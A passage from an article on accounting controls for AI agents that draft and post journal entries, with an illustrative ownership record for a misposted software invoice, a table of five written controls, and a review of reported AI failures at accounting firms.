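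Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent. Fulmore advises companies to decide before launch what error rate or exception volume will require stopping it, and who will make that decision. That authority means little if stopping the agent would make the company miss its reporting deadline. If the agent handles 3,000 entries a month and people need five minutes for each, doing its work by hand takes 250 hours a month. A less drastic option, such as letting the agent keep drafting while people approve every entry, can make the decision easier.

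### Five controls to put in writing

In an August 2026 *CPA Practice Advisor* article, accounting professor Fulmore proposed five controls that a company should write down before letting an agent work on a live month-end close.

| Written control | What it should contain | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory | Each agent's task, the accounts it affects, what it can read and write, and one named owner | An agent that nobody knows about or answers for |
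| Evidence an auditor can replay | Inputs, steps, exceptions and the basis for each match | An entry that nobody can explain later |
| Human sign-off scaled to risk | Names in the close checklist, with more review for larger or more subjective items | An approval that everyone assumes someone else gave |
| Third-party assurance | What the supplier's report covers and how the company fills the gaps | Reliance on a report that doesn't cover the AI |
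| Monitoring and an exit | Normal error and exception rates, a limit for stopping, and who can stop the agent | An agent that slowly gets worse while everyone keeps using it |

Fulmore suggests that companies put all five in a one-page memo, have the controller sign and date it, and give it to their auditors before being asked. This is practical advice for a small company, though nobody has tested whether companies that follow it make fewer errors.

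The inventory gives each agent a single owner, but that owner may not be the person who accepts a particular entry. If the controller signs the memo and appears as the owner of every agent, a reader can't tell who approved the software invoice. So the company also needs a record for each entry, or for each group of entries that post under the same policy.

### An ownership record for the software invoice

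The table shows such a record filled in for two versions of the example, with invented names. In the first, a reviewer corrects the AI's draft. In the second, the company's policy is much looser than it should be, and the entry posts automatically.

| Field | A reviewer corrects the entry | The entry posts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | Invoice agent 2, under its own identity | Invoice agent 2, under its own identity |
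| System owner | Novak, finance systems manager | Novak, finance systems manager |
| Policy and policy owner | Agent may draft but not post; Hughes, controller | Agent may post up to $150,000 for suppliers the company has paid before; Hughes, controller |
| AI's proposal | Software expense $120,000 | Software expense $120,000 |
| Accepted by | Keller, reviewer, on 2 October | No person; posted under the policy on 1 October |
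| Recorded reason | "Contract runs 1 October to 30 September, so nine months belong to next year" | Known supplier, amount within limit, confidence score 99% |
| Entry posted | Prepaid software $120,000, then $10,000 of expense a month | Software expense $120,000 |
| Who found the error, when and how | Keller, 2 October, by reading the contract | Ortiz, budget manager, 4 November, by comparing October's spending with the budget |
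| Correction | Made before posting | $110,000 moved from software expense to prepaid software, dated 31 October |
| Follow-up | Novak finds out why the agent missed the contract | Hughes lowers the limit and has the team check other annual contracts |
| **Decision owner** | **Keller** | **Hughes** |

Keller owns the first decision because Keller had the contract, could reject the draft, and rejected it. If Keller had approved the wrong entry with the contract available, Keller would still own the decision. If the approval screen had hidden the contract and Keller had no other way to get it, Hughes would have to answer for a review that couldn't work.

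In the second version, Hughes owns the decision despite never having seen the invoice. The agent did what the policy allowed, and its only authority came from Hughes. Nobody sent the invoice to Keller, so blaming Keller for missing it would be an example of Elish's crumple zone.

If the policy had set a limit of $2,000 and the software had failed to enforce it, Novak would answer for the faulty limit, and the company couldn't fairly say that Hughes had accepted the entry. Hughes would still have to make sure that someone corrected the accounts. To tell these cases apart, the company has to keep the policy as it stood on 1 October and a list of later changes.

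The officers certify the accounts in both versions. October falls in the company's last quarter, so the annual report is the first to include the invoice. In both versions, someone corrected the error before the officers signed.

The row on who found the error can help a company answer questions from regulators. PLI's *An SEC Comment on a Control Deficiency* reproduces a letter in which SEC staff asked a company about errors it had corrected in the accounts of its Turkish operations. Although the company had described the errors as immaterial, the staff asked who identified them, when and how, and whether a control deficiency had caused them. A company with a record like the one above could answer these questions quickly.

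### Reported failures so far

A web search and a news search found no restatement or disclosed material weakness that a company blamed on AI-generated journal entries. The searches didn't cover SEC and PCAOB enforcement orders, which could include such a case.

The best-known recent AI failures at accounting firms involve reports written for clients or the public. Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government department in October 2025 after submitting a report with invented citations, and a similar incident followed at Deloitte Canada. In May 2026, EY Canada recalled a report in which up to 60% of the references were affected, according to AB magazine. These cases show that large firms can publish AI output without adequate checking, but none involved a company's ledger. The AI errors that executives reported in the Workiva survey may not have changed the accounts either.

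The causes that companies usually report for restatements and material weaknesses are older. Questions about whether something counts as debt or equity appeared in 27% of restatements in 2025, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, and have been the most common issue in each of the 20 years it covers. Deloitte attributes 64% of the material weaknesses disclosed over a recent 12-month period to a lack of adequate personnel operating controls.

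These categories could hide problems with AI. If a company's reviewers approved a year of wrong drafts because they had 36 seconds for each, the company might well report that it had too few qualified accountants and never mention the software that wrote the entries.
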